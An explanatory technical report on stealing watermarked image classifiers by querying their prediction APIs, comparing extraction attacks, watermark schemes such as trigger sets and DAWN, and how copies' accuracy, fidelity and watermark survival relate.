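# Stealing Watermarked Classifiers by Query: What the Copy Keeps and What Watermark Removal Changes

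## What does it mean to steal a watermarked classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Today it is almost always a neural network. Training a good one takes labelled data, computing power and expert work, so many owners keep the trained model on their own servers and sell access to it. Customers send pictures through a prediction API (an interface for queries from other programs) and get answers back. A customer who sends enough pictures can train a new model on the answers that does much the same job, without ever seeing the original's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this model extraction. One proposed remedy is a watermark, a secret set of inputs for which the owner has trained the model to give unusual answers. If a rival's model gives the same unusual answers, the owner has evidence that it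 was derived from the original. This report calls the owner's model the original and the thief's model the copy. Researchers also call the original the victim, target or source model, and the copy the stolen, extracted or surrogate model.

Research on stealing models by query and research on watermarking them began separately. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models trained in their own accounts as the victims. With 650 queries to Amazon's service, they extracted a logistic regression model for digit recognition, which is far simpler than a deep network. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, and Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep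 Neural Networks with Watermarking*, showed how to put a watermark into the behaviour of a deep network. However, Adi and colleagues were concerned with a customer who buys the model itself and passes it on, rather than a thief who copies it by query.

### From the owner's training run to the accusation

An example classifier sorts small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset used in many of this field's experiments. The classes include automobile, truck and frog.

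The owner starts by embedding the watermark. Adi and colleagues gathered 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, so one might be labelled "automobile". These images and their labels are the trigger set. The researchers then trained a network on ordinary photographs, adding two trigger images to every batch. The trained network gave the assigned answer on the whole trigger set and still classified 93.81% of the ordinary test photographs correctly. Such networks have far more parameters than they need to classify photographs, and the spare capacity lets them memorise arbitrary answers. Security researchers call this kind of planted behaviour a backdoor.

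Besides abstract art, some owners use ordinary pictures with a word such as "TEST" written across them or a particular noise pattern added. *ComMark* (2025) uses both methods as points of comparison. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stamps a learned pattern on 500 images from the source class "truck" and assigns them the label "frog". Whatever the trigger set, the owner should deposit it, or a cryptographic commitment to it, somewhere with a timestamp before any dispute begins. Otherwise anybody could examine a finished model, find inputs that it gets wrong, and present them as a watermark.

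The thief uses the classifier as a paying customer, sending pictures (the query data) and recording the answers. Each answer is either a soft label, which gives a probability for every class (say 0.81 for truck, 0.15 for automobile and the remaining 0.04 spread over the other eight), or a hard label, which gives only the top class, truck. In their experiments, Mei and colleagues let one kind of thief send 50,000 real pictures and another send 20 million synthetic ones generated by a second network. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Google's service in 2016, the smaller attack would cost $25.

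With the answers in hand the thief trains the copy. For hard labels this is ordinary training, with the original in the place of a human labeller. For soft labels the thief tries to bring the copy's probabilities close to the original's. Mei and colleagues simulate such a thief, and the quantity that their simulated thief minimises over a batch of $n$ pictures is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_f(x_i)\,\|\,p_g(x_i)\big)$$

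where $p_f(x_i)$ and $p_g(x_i)$ are the probabilities that original and copy give for picture $x_i$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

The thief therefore stands in a very different relation to the two models. To the original the thief has only black-box access: inputs go in and answers come out. An owner can reinforce that wall with firewalls, secure hardware or computation on encrypted models, but as Asokan, in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, points out, none of this prevents theft by query, because the answers themselves leak what the thief needs. To the copy the thief has white-box access, that is, full access to every parameter, for the simple reason that the thief chose the architecture and ran the training. (A thief who got hold of the original's file by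 breaking in would have white-box access to that too. Theft by query never gives it.)

The copy starts from fresh parameters and learns only from the original's answers to the thief's queries, so it may not inherit everything the original contains. If none of those queries resembles a trigger image, nothing in the copy's training data carries the watermark, and the thief removes it without trying. For this reason, *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, lists model extraction as one of three categories of removal attack, along with changing the model's parameters and altering its inputs before classification.

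*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) gives a clear example, using classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector. The thief trained new copies on hard labels. On all four datasets, the copies agreed closely with the originals on ordinary inputs, but their answers on the trigger inputs were at chance in every configuration, including the conventional neural networks also tested. The paper explains that the thief queried only ordinary data, and the trigger inputs were far outside it. The result does not generalise to every watermark, because some owners design trigger sets to carry over to the copy.

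The early proof by Adi and colleagues that their watermark is unremovable assumes an adversary who works in much less time than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. It therefore doesn't cover a thief who trains a whole new model on answers purchased from the watermarked classifier.

The copy is now on the thief's machine, and the thief may process it further before offering it to anyone. Fine-tuning continues the training on additional data. Pruning sets small parameters to zero, and quantisation stores parameters at lower numerical precision. The thief can also extract the copy a second time, into another new model. More targeted methods try to guess where trigger inputs might lie. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the thief 5% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 data and full use of the copy's parameters to do this. Mei and colleagues assume the thief knows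 that a watermark exists but not what form it takes. Such a thief can check the copy's accuracy on any labelled pictures at hand, but cannot measure whether the watermark is gone without the trigger set.

Later, the owner finds a competing service and suspects it is a copy. The owner sends it the trigger images as ordinary queries, counts how many get the assigned answers, and compares the count with a threshold fixed in advance. Xiao and colleagues describe this whole process as a game. The owner wins if the evidence identifies the copy, and otherwise the thief wins. The owner also loses if the evidence points to an innocent model.

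This last stage has two limits. First, the owner can test only a model that answers queries, so a thief who keeps the copy for private use escapes detection. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) expressly excludes this case. Second, a watermark does nothing to hinder the extraction itself, as *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on the theft of language models, stresses. The thief has already trained the copy by the time the owner detects the theft, so a watermark can only act as a deterrent.

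### The measurements

Six quantities describe the outcome of such a theft. Here $f_0$ is the owner's classifier without a watermark, $f$ is the watermarked original, $g$ is the copy, and $h$ is an unrelated model. The test set has $n$ pictures $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and the trigger set has $m$ inputs $t_j$ with assigned answers $a_j$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The right-hand column gives invented values for a test set of 1,000 pictures and a trigger set of 100 inputs.

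| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (here of the original) | $Acc(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$ | 925 of 1,000 correct: 92.5% |
| Fidelity | $Fid(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$ | same label on 900 of 1,000: 90.0% |
| Watermark success rate (here of the copy) | $WSR(g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[g(t_j)=a_j]$ | 62 of 100 assigned answers: 62% |
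| False-positive baseline | $WSR(h)$ | 8 of 100 assigned answers: 8% |
| Embedding loss | $Acc(f_0)-Acc(f)$ | 93.0% − 92.5% = 0.5 points |
| Stealing loss | $Acc(f)-Acc(g)$ | 92.5% − 88.0% = 4.5 points |

Accuracy is the share of inputs a model labels correctly, while fidelity is the share on which the copy agrees with the original. In the invented example, the copy is right on 880 pictures but agrees with the original on 900. This is possible if both models are right on 860 pictures and make the same mistake on another 40. Tramèr and colleagues used this measure in 2016, subtracting from 1 the share of test inputs on which the two models disagree. Lukas and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean low embedding loss, that is, that embedding the watermark reduces the original's accuracy only slightly.

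Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose the original gives the assigned answer on every trigger input, as it does in most experiments. Then $a_j = f(t_j)$, and the copy's watermark success rate is its fidelity on the trigger set. Whether the watermark survives a theft therefore depends on whether the copy, trained on the original's answers to ordinary pictures, also agrees with the original on these very unusual inputs.

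A watermark success rate has to be compared with a baseline, the rate for a model that has never seen the trigger set. Adi and colleagues measured baselines of 7.0% for a CIFAR-10 model and 1.0% for a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Guessing would give roughly these rates when the owner draws the labels at random. For the stamped pictures of Mei and colleagues, the baseline averaged only 0.32% on CIFAR-10, probably because each picture is made from an ordinary photograph and an innocent model gives the photograph's natural label. A 10% success rate on a suspect CIFAR-10 model would therefore be suspicious with the stamped pictures, though unremarkable with Adi and colleagues' trigger set.

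Embedding loss can be negative. The CIFAR-10 model of Adi and colleagues had a test accuracy of 93.42% without the watermark and 93.81% with it, a loss of −0.39 points. This difference is best read as noise between training runs. Stealing loss is measured from the watermarked original, so the two losses add up. In the invented example, the copy is 5.0 points worse than the classifier the owner could have had without a watermark.

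### Where the watermark sits

Owners have three places to put a watermark, and only two of them matter against theft by query.

The oldest way to watermark a classifier is to write the mark into its parameters. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents a scheme whose mark remained complete after pruning removed 65% of the parameters. That durability helps against someone who steals the model file. But a thief who works by query never receives the parameters and trains new ones, perhaps in a different architecture, so the mark isn't copied. Even if it were, the owner would need to read the suspect model's parameters to find it, and a rival service exposes only its answers.

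A trigger set puts the watermark in the model's behaviour instead. Lukas and colleagues divide these schemes by whether the owner needs a trained model to make the triggers. Adi's abstract images do not depend on the model. Other schemes use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a particular model misclassifies them, and the owner has to compute these from the model. In both cases the owner can verify the watermark with queries alone. Only the original's answers pass to the copy, so a behavioural watermark could pass with them. However, Szyller and colleagues judged in 2019 that the existing ones were ineffective against extraction, since the thief trains the copy, and Asokan repeats this judgement. It fits the early designs better than newer ones such as that of Mei and colleagues, which simulate the theft during embedding.

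Szyller and colleagues drew a different conclusion and moved the watermark into the answers. Their system, DAWN, leaves the original as it is and sits in front of the prediction API, where it returns wrong answers to a small fraction of queries, for example under 0.5%. A keyed hash function turns each incoming picture $x$, together with a secret key $K$, into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same picture. With $r$ as the chosen fraction, DAWN falsifies the answer whenever

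$$\text{HMAC}(K,x)_{[0,127]} < r \cdot 2^{128}$$

where the left side is the first 128 bits of the hash. The remaining bits determine how the system shuffles the highest class probabilities to make the wrong answer. The thief trains on these answers along with the rest, and the falsified queries become the trigger set. At a rate of 0.5%, a thief who sends 50,000 pictures would collect about 250 of them. Because the trigger set consists of one customer's queries, it also identifies which customer did the copying. The price is that DAWN cannot tell thieves from honest customers, who receive wrong answers at the same rate; Szyller and colleagues put the cost at 0.03 to 0.5% of accuracy. The owner also gives up the choice of triggers, since the thief decides which pictures to send.

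### What each side wants

An owner needs four things from a watermark. The protected model must stay useful, which means the embedding loss must be small. The watermark must survive in the copy, rarely flag an independently trained model as stolen, and withstand whatever the thief later does to the copy. Xiao and colleagues list six criteria, including that the thief should be unable to detect the watermark, but most disputes depend on the four above.

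These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Watermarking can make the original model less useful. When Xiao and colleagues tested existing schemes, two of them lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Survival and usefulness trade off directly in the method of Mei and colleagues, where one coefficient sets how much weight ordinary accuracy gets relative to the watermark. Raising it makes the watermark less likely to survive a theft. Helping a watermark survive can also make accusations less fair. An earlier scheme that Mei and colleagues discuss adjusts the trigger inputs until a simulated copy reproduces the assigned answers, but unrelated models may then start to reproduce them too. To guard against this, the scheme also trains against a few independent models.

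False accusations can also be deliberate. Asokan warns that a malicious accuser could register adversarial examples as a watermark, choosing ones that many independent models misclassify in the same way. A timestamp does not prevent this, because the accuser can register the false trigger set well in advance. Research so far has focused much more on dishonest suspects than on dishonest accusers.

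The thief wants an accurate copy with no detectable watermark. Adi and colleagues observe that setting every parameter to zero would erase any watermark, but this would also destroy the model. Lukas and colleagues therefore call a removal attack effective only if the resulting model has high test accuracy and does not retain the watermark. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking* (2019) presented one black-box and one white-box attack that achieved both against early schemes, without the owner's labelled training data or the trigger set. Ideally, the thief would also use few queries and little computing time.

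This list leaves out high fidelity, which matters to some attackers, such as a spammer who copies a filter to find messages that the real filter will let through. A thief who wants to run a rival service cares about correct answers, so a copy that avoided some of the original's mistakes would be better. The answers assigned to the trigger inputs are such mistakes, so a copy that fails to learn them loses no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

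## How accurate is the copy?

On CIFAR-10, a thief who sends suitable pictures and gets soft labels back typically gets a copy two to five percentage points less accurate than the original. Hard labels, unsuitable pictures or few queries widen the gap, which can become very wide when the classifier has a hundred or more classes. If the watermark made the original less accurate, the copy is usually less accurate too, and the thief can do little about that.

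### Choosing the query data

The simplest source of query data is a large collection of public images, which is what Knockoff, an attack published in 2019, uses. The images need no labels, because the original classifier supplies them, and they don't have to show the classes it recognises. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a version in which the thief uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to pick the most useful images.

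A thief who has more pictures than the budget allows can select them actively, as in the ActiveThief attack. The thief sends a first batch, trains a provisional copy on the answers, and uses that copy to rank the remaining pictures, for instance by how uncertain its answers are. The thief then sends the highest-ranked ones. MExMI, a later attack, adds membership inference, which estimates whether a given picture was in a model's training data, to favour pictures like those the original learned from. When Xiao and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the simulated thief could choose from 5% of the original's training pictures and many unrelated ones from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

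Other attacks start with a few relevant pictures and generate more from them. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) gives a typical schedule for a ten-class problem, starting with ten pictures per class, or 100 in all. In each round, the thief trains a copy on everything labelled so far, uses it to alter each picture slightly, and sends the altered versions to the original classifier for labelling. This doubles the collection every round, so after ten rounds the thief has used $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ queries. The alterations push pictures towards the boundary where the copy changes its answer, so the new labels correct the copy where it is least reliable. However, all the pictures are still variations on the first 100.

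A thief with no pictures can have a second network generate them. In DFME (data-free model extraction), this generator and the copy train against each other. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the copy and the original disagree, and the copy learns to match the original on them. Training the generator requires knowing how the original's answer would change if the picture changed slightly. The thief could calculate this with white-box access, but with black-box access has to estimate it by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers. This helps explain why the attack needs so many queries. At the 2016 price given earlier, 20 million synthetic pictures would cost $10,000.

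Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because the attacks make very different assumptions about the thief. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared fairly. Few of the papers stated these assumptions, so the reviewers mostly had to infer them from the experiments. Comparisons within a single paper are therefore more informative.

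### Soft labels, hard labels and synthetic pictures

Mei and colleagues made such a comparison by running Knockoff twice against the same watermarked originals, once with soft labels and once with hard labels, and then running DFME. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original and the copy were both ResNet-18s, which are standard 18-layer convolutional networks. Knockoff used 50,000 queries on these two datasets, and DFME used 20 million. For the third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the original was a MobileViT-s, a small network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The table gives average test accuracies over five trials for originals carrying the researchers' own T2S watermark.

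| Dataset | Original | Knockoff, soft labels | Knockoff, hard labels | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.54% | 86.87% | 82.01% | 85.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.02% | 65.27% | 59.49% | 30.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.01% | 48.46% | 36.39% | 12.19% |

With soft labels, the stealing loss is under 5 points on every dataset. With hard labels, it rises from 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 10.5 on CIFAR-100 and 13.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. DFME beats the hard-label attack on CIFAR-10, using 400 times as many queries, but its copy has less than half of the original's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about a quarter on Tiny-ImageNet. Mei and colleagues ran the same tests on four other watermarks and found the same pattern. For an original with one of the older watermarks, DFME produced a CIFAR-10 copy that matched the original's accuracy of 89.32%.

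Hard labels reduce the copy's accuracy more when there are more classes, because the number of distinctions the copy must learn grows much faster than the information in each label. A hard label selects one of $K$ classes, so it carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and 6.6 for a hundred. The copy has to distinguish every pair of classes, and there are 45 pairs among ten classes but 4,950 among a hundred. The same 50,000 queries also provide fewer examples per class, about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. If a picture of an oak is labeled "oak", the thief learns nothing about how much it resembles a maple or a willow. A soft label gives a probability for each class, so one answer helps the copy distinguish many pairs.

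DFME doesn't require the generated pictures to look like real photographs, so the copy can agree with the original on them and still disagree on the test set. This is probably a bigger problem than a shortage of queries, since 20 million queries still average 200,000 per class on CIFAR-100. With ten broad classes, a generator may well produce the features that separate them, but with a hundred or more it can easily miss whole classes, or the details that distinguish similar ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Tiny-ImageNet pictures, for example, have four times as many pixels, which also makes them harder to generate.

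*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers, and every one that compared soft and hard labels also found that soft labels gave better copies. The difference can be very large when the query data is unrelated to the classifier's task. In one attack from the review, the thief sent 100,000 unrelated pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 94.60%. The soft-label copy reached 88.20%, and the hard-label copy only 53.60%. A picture of a chair fits none of CIFAR-10's classes, so a hard label of "truck" for it is close to arbitrary. The full list of probabilities still shows which of the chair's features the original associates with trucks, ships or horses.

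### When the thief lacks the training pictures

The default thief in Mei and colleagues' experiments queries the original with pictures from its own training set, which few real thieves would have. For the two CIFAR datasets, 50,000 queries are enough to send the whole training set. A thief who already had those pictures would need the original only to label them. The accuracies in the table therefore make the attack look more effective than it would usually be, by an amount that depends on the kind of label.

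The advantage can disappear with soft labels. Mei and colleagues repeated the soft-label attack on CIFAR-10 with other query data. Pictures from STL-10, a public dataset whose ten classes largely match those of CIFAR-10, produced a copy with 87.78% accuracy, slightly better than the 86.87% from the original's training pictures. Tiny-ImageNet pictures gave 87.49%. This is probably because a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class for pictures it trained on, so those soft labels contain little more than the class. Its soft labels for unfamiliar pictures spread the probability more widely, which gives the thief more information.

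The pictures still have to be varied and reasonably close to the task. CIFAR-100 pictures, which show other kinds of things, produced a CIFAR-10 copy with only 82.30% accuracy. A CIFAR-100 copy made with CIFAR-10 pictures reached 59.24%, against 65.27% with the original's training pictures and 65.44% with Tiny-ImageNet. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a much worse case, in which the pictures matched the task poorly and there were too few queries. The original scored 85.72% and the soft-label copy 34.69%. The survey counts this as recovering meaningful behaviour, but nobody could sell such a copy as a substitute for the original.

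A thief who gets only hard labels can make a better copy with the original's training pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues tried 180 attack set-ups against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, none of them watermarked, and always gave the thief hard labels. With 45,000 queries from the original's training data, ResNet-18 copies reached about 95%. With 45,000 from CINIC-10, another public dataset with the same ten classes, they reached between 87.59% and 91.44%, depending on which classifier they copied, which is four to eight points lower. The researchers consider this kind of query data, relevant but from a different source, a highly plausible choice for a real thief, but only 18% of the papers they reviewed had tested it.

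### The copy's architecture and starting point

A thief who doesn't know the original's architecture has to choose one for the copy. Matching the original's architecture matters less than choosing a network that suits the task. In Mei and colleagues' soft-label tests against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a copy using WRN-16-4, a different convolutional network, was more accurate (88.96%) than one using ResNet-18 (86.87%). Two transformer-based networks did worse, at 83.04% for MobileViT-s and 70.81% for ViT-s, which Mei and colleagues attribute to transformers' need for larger and better training sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the original was a MobileViT-s, a ResNet-18 copy reached 53.46%, more than three points above the original. The stealing loss was negative because ResNet-18 suited the task better than MobileViT-s.

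The copy's accuracy also depends on how well the thief trains it, and published experiments may underestimate what good training can achieve. A classifier usually gets nearly all its own training pictures right. If so, the hard labels that Mei and colleagues' thief received for CIFAR-10 were almost the same as the true labels, and a ResNet-18 trained on them should come close to the 90.05% accuracy of their unwatermarked ResNet-18. Their copy reached only 82.01%. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a smaller network, SimpleNet, from scratch on 45,000 hard labels for the same kind of pictures and got just over 90%. The most plausible explanation is that Mei and colleagues trained their copies less thoroughly. A thief who trained more thoroughly could then expect better accuracy than the hard-label column suggests, at least on CIFAR-10.

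A thief can also download a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on the original's answers. Oliynyk and colleagues did this with their ResNet copies, several of which became more accurate than the classifiers they copied. One original had an accuracy of 91.76%, and its best copy had 96.29%. Much of that copy's ability came from ImageNet rather than the original, so its accuracy overstates how much the thief took.

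### How accuracy grows with the number of queries

Oliynyk and colleagues repeated their attacks with five query budgets. The table shows the accuracy of the copies of a ResNet-34 that was trained from scratch and was itself 93.61% accurate. The original model returned only hard labels. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model.

| Copy and query data | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
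|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet from scratch, original's training data | 50.41% | 72.28% | 79.55% | 85.15% | 90.45% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, original's training data | 82.31% | 89.11% | 92.01% | 93.35% | 95.29% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 82.19% | 84.83% | 87.32% | 89.43% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-18, generated pictures | 66.06% | 69.44% | 73.72% | 76.31% | 77.10% |

Additional queries soon help less. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 5,000 added 22 points to the copy trained from scratch, while increasing it from 20,000 to 45,000 added only about five. Starting from a pre-trained network helps most when the thief has few queries. The pre-trained ResNet-18 was 32 points ahead of SimpleNet after 1,000 queries and 5 points ahead after 45,000. The architecture explains some of this difference, but SimpleNet's final score shows that it can learn the task reasonably well.

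More queries don't make up for poor pictures. A copy made with 45,000 queries on generated pictures was less accurate than one made with 1,000 queries on pictures from the original's training data. The thief might not notice, because the copy scored 95.08% on generated pictures held back for checking, about 18 points above its accuracy on the real test set. With CINIC-10, whose pictures are harder than those of CIFAR-10, the thief would underestimate the copy instead. One copy scored 71.02% in the thief's own check, but its real accuracy was 89.43%.

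Active selection can greatly reduce the number of queries a thief needs, provided the thief can make enough to get started. With 10,000 generated pictures, it improved the copies by 3.6 to 4.9 points over random choice. In the case shown in the table, the copy scored 78.51%, higher than when all 45,000 generated pictures were used. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active selection sometimes made the copy worse. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the first batch was then too small for the provisional copy to identify useful pictures. Slightly altered pictures, much like those in the seed attacks, helped less consistently.

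The method of selecting queries also affects the copy's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues gave ActiveThief and MExMI the same budget of 25,000 queries against several watermarked CIFAR-10 classifiers, and MExMI's copies were more accurate every time, by 0.7 to 5.4 points.

Oliynyk and colleagues present their attack with generated pictures as evidence that a thief without data doesn't need millions of queries. The best earlier hard-label attacks they list for such a thief used 8 million queries and produced copies with accuracies of 84.51% and 87.93%, so 78.51% from 10,000 is impressive. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Stable Diffusion and the pre-trained ResNet-18 had already learned from enormous numbers of real photographs, while a DFME thief trains the generator from scratch. This hardly reassures an owner, though, since anyone can download the pre-trained models.

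An owner could try to reduce the copy's accuracy by giving some wrong answers. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two such defences, tuned to change about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copy lost no more than one point of accuracy. DAWN falsifies under 0.5% of answers, so it should barely affect how useful the copy is.

### The copy inherits the cost of the watermark

In all of these attacks, the copy learns from the original's outputs, and a watermark can make those outputs less useful for training. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 classifiers, which were 93.55% accurate before watermarking. They tested four ways of making the trigger set. Blend lays a faint pattern over ordinary pictures, and EWE (entangled watermark embedding) trains the network to process triggers and ordinary pictures with the same internal features. MEA-Defender makes each trigger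 out of pictures from two classes. The margin-based watermark relabels ordinary pictures and pushes them away from the boundaries between classes. The copies in the table come from the MExMI attack.

| Watermark | Original | Copy | Embedding loss | Stealing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 93.55% | 89.97% | 0.00 points | 3.58 points |
| EWE | 91.98% | 89.15% | 1.57 points | 2.83 points |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 82.15% | 7.62 points | 3.78 points |
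| Margin-based | 73.77% | 71.32% | 19.78 points | 2.45 points |

The stealing loss varies only from 2.5 to 3.8 points. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the best and worst copies already existed between the originals. ActiveThief's copies were less accurate overall but ranked in the same order. The pattern also held with 5,000 queries on ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. The unmarked classifier was 88.12% accurate on this dataset. MEA-Defender reduced accuracy to 74.36%, and MExMI's copy reached 71.87%.

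Xiao and colleagues say embedding the margin-based watermark lowers accuracy so much because the watermark doesn't work with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on varied versions of each picture, such as shifted or flipped ones. They have some evidence for this, because the marked classifier's accuracy rose from 73.77% to 82.50% when they trained it further with augmentation. They attribute MEA-Defender's large drop in accuracy to the complexity of its loss function, the quantity that training minimises, but they don't test this separately. Their claim that both watermarks lower accuracy by more than 10% holds for MEA-Defender on ImageNette but not on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 7.62 points.

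These losses depend on more than the watermark. Yang and colleagues tested the same methods on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, whose accuracy without a watermark was about 85%. MEA-Defender lowered accuracy by only 0.82 points, and accuracy with the margin-based watermark was 3.65 points higher than without it. EWE's embedding loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 points in Mei and colleagues' tests, 1.57 in Xiao and colleagues' and 4.14 in Yang and colleagues'. The margin-based result may be due to the smaller network benefiting less from augmentation, and so losing less accuracy when the owner stops using it. An owner can't take the embedding loss from a published table and has to measure it on their own classifier.

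A watermark that lowers the classifier's accuracy is a poor way for the owner to spoil the copy, because honest customers also get the less accurate answers. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the thief's service would still be only two to four points less accurate than the owner's.

A thief who starts from ImageNet weights might recover some of the accuracy lost to the watermark. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, pre-trained copies were sometimes more accurate than their originals, partly because a copy learns the original's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. But those originals had no watermarks, and the largest improvement was less than five points, while the margin-based watermark lowered accuracy by almost 20.

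## Does the copy behave like the original in other respects?

A copy can come within a few points of the original's accuracy and still differ from it in many ways. On ordinary pictures, copies tend to match the original's answer more often than the correct one, because they learn some of the original's mistakes. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the copy has inherited the watermark, or that it treats each person and group as the original does. The copy can also inherit some of the original's resistance to adversarial examples.

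### The limits that accuracy places on fidelity

Two accuracy figures already limit how often the models can agree. Call the original's accuracy $a$, the copy's accuracy $b$ and the fidelity $F$, all measured on the same test set. The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The original is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the pictures and the copy on $1-b$, so they disagree on at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ and agree on at least $a+b-1$. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states this limit as a lemma. The upper limit comes from the pictures that only one model gets right, since the two necessarily disagree there. The share of such pictures is at least the difference between the two accuracies. Therefore

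$$a+b-1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

How often two classifiers disagree can vary widely, even when both are good. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), a classifier that is 90% accurate and one that is 91% accurate may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. Even equal accuracies are weak evidence that a copy behaves like the original, because *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that they can be a coincidence.

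Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as well as accuracy in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The EWE original was 91.98% accurate and its MExMI copy 89.15%, so fidelity had to lie between 81.13% and 97.17%. The measured fidelity was 91.52%. Because this is higher than the copy's accuracy, the two models must make some of the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Let $s$ be the share of pictures on which both models give the same wrong answer. Both models can't be right more often than the less accurate one is, so $s$ is at least the fidelity minus that model's accuracy.

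There is also a maximum. Together, the two models' error rates come to $(1-a)+(1-b)$. Each shared mistake uses up two of these errors, one from each model, and each disagreement uses up at least one. This gives $2s+(1-F)\le(1-a)+(1-b)$, and so

$$F-\min(a,b)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-a-b+F)$$

The table gives both pairs of limits for the MExMI copies. The fourth column divides the limits on $s$ by the original's error rate, which gives limits on the share of the original's mistakes that the copy repeats.

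| Watermark | Possible fidelity | Measured fidelity | Original's mistakes repeated by the copy | Copy's watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 81.13–97.17% | 91.52% | 30–65% | 99.65% |
| Blend | 83.52–96.42% | 91.57% | 25–62% | 42.96% |
| MEA-Defender | 68.08–96.22% | 84.31% | 15–58% | 99.20% |
| Margin-based | 45.09–97.55% | 86.99% | 60–80% | 10.00% |

The clearest case is the margin-based watermark, where the copy was only 71.32% accurate but agreed with the original on 86.99% of the test pictures. The two models therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 15.67% of the pictures, or about 60% of the original's errors. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the models would have shared a wrong answer on less than 1% of the pictures.

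Part of this overlap would probably exist without any theft, because some pictures are hard for every classifier. Two models trained separately may both mistake the same blurred cat for a dog. But the copy also learns from the original's wrong answers to the thief's queries. The margin-based original was wrong on about a quarter of the test pictures, so if it did as badly on the query data, many of the thief's labels were wrong. Researchers would have to compare the original with an independent model of similar accuracy to find out how much of the overlap comes from copying.

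By the same limits, even this copy was right on 90 to 97% of the pictures that the original got right, but it repeated only 60 to 80% of the original's mistakes.

Copies also share the original's mistakes in attacks that use generated pictures. *CaBaGe* (2024), which presents one such attack, reports that the copies' fidelity (their agreement with the original) was higher than their accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. With soft labels, fidelity was 97.32% on CIFAR-10 and 89.56% on CIFAR-100. With hard labels, it fell to 90.98% and 70.54%. The type of label therefore affects fidelity much as it affects accuracy, with a larger effect when there are a hundred classes.

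The copy can also avoid some of the original's mistakes. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting extraction attacks, sorts test pictures into ten groups by difficulty. The copies' accuracy and fidelity fell as the pictures got harder. On the two hardest groups, however, the Knockoff copies came close to the originals' accuracy, partly because they correctly classified some pictures that the originals got wrong. The paper suggests soft labels made this possible. An original that wrongly answers "dog" for a picture of a cat may still give "cat" a high probability, and a copy trained on many such answers can learn to answer "cat".

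### High fidelity with and without the watermark

The four copies in the table show no simple relationship between fidelity and how much of the watermark survives. The EWE and Blend copies have almost the same fidelity, 91.52% and 91.57%, but the EWE copy gave the assigned answer on 99.65% of its trigger inputs and the Blend copy on only 42.96%. Both originals had watermark success rates above 99.8%, so the difference arose during the theft. MEA-Defender's copy had the lowest fidelity of the four but kept nearly the whole watermark. The margin-based copy had higher fidelity, but its watermark success rate was the same as that of a model that had never been watermarked.

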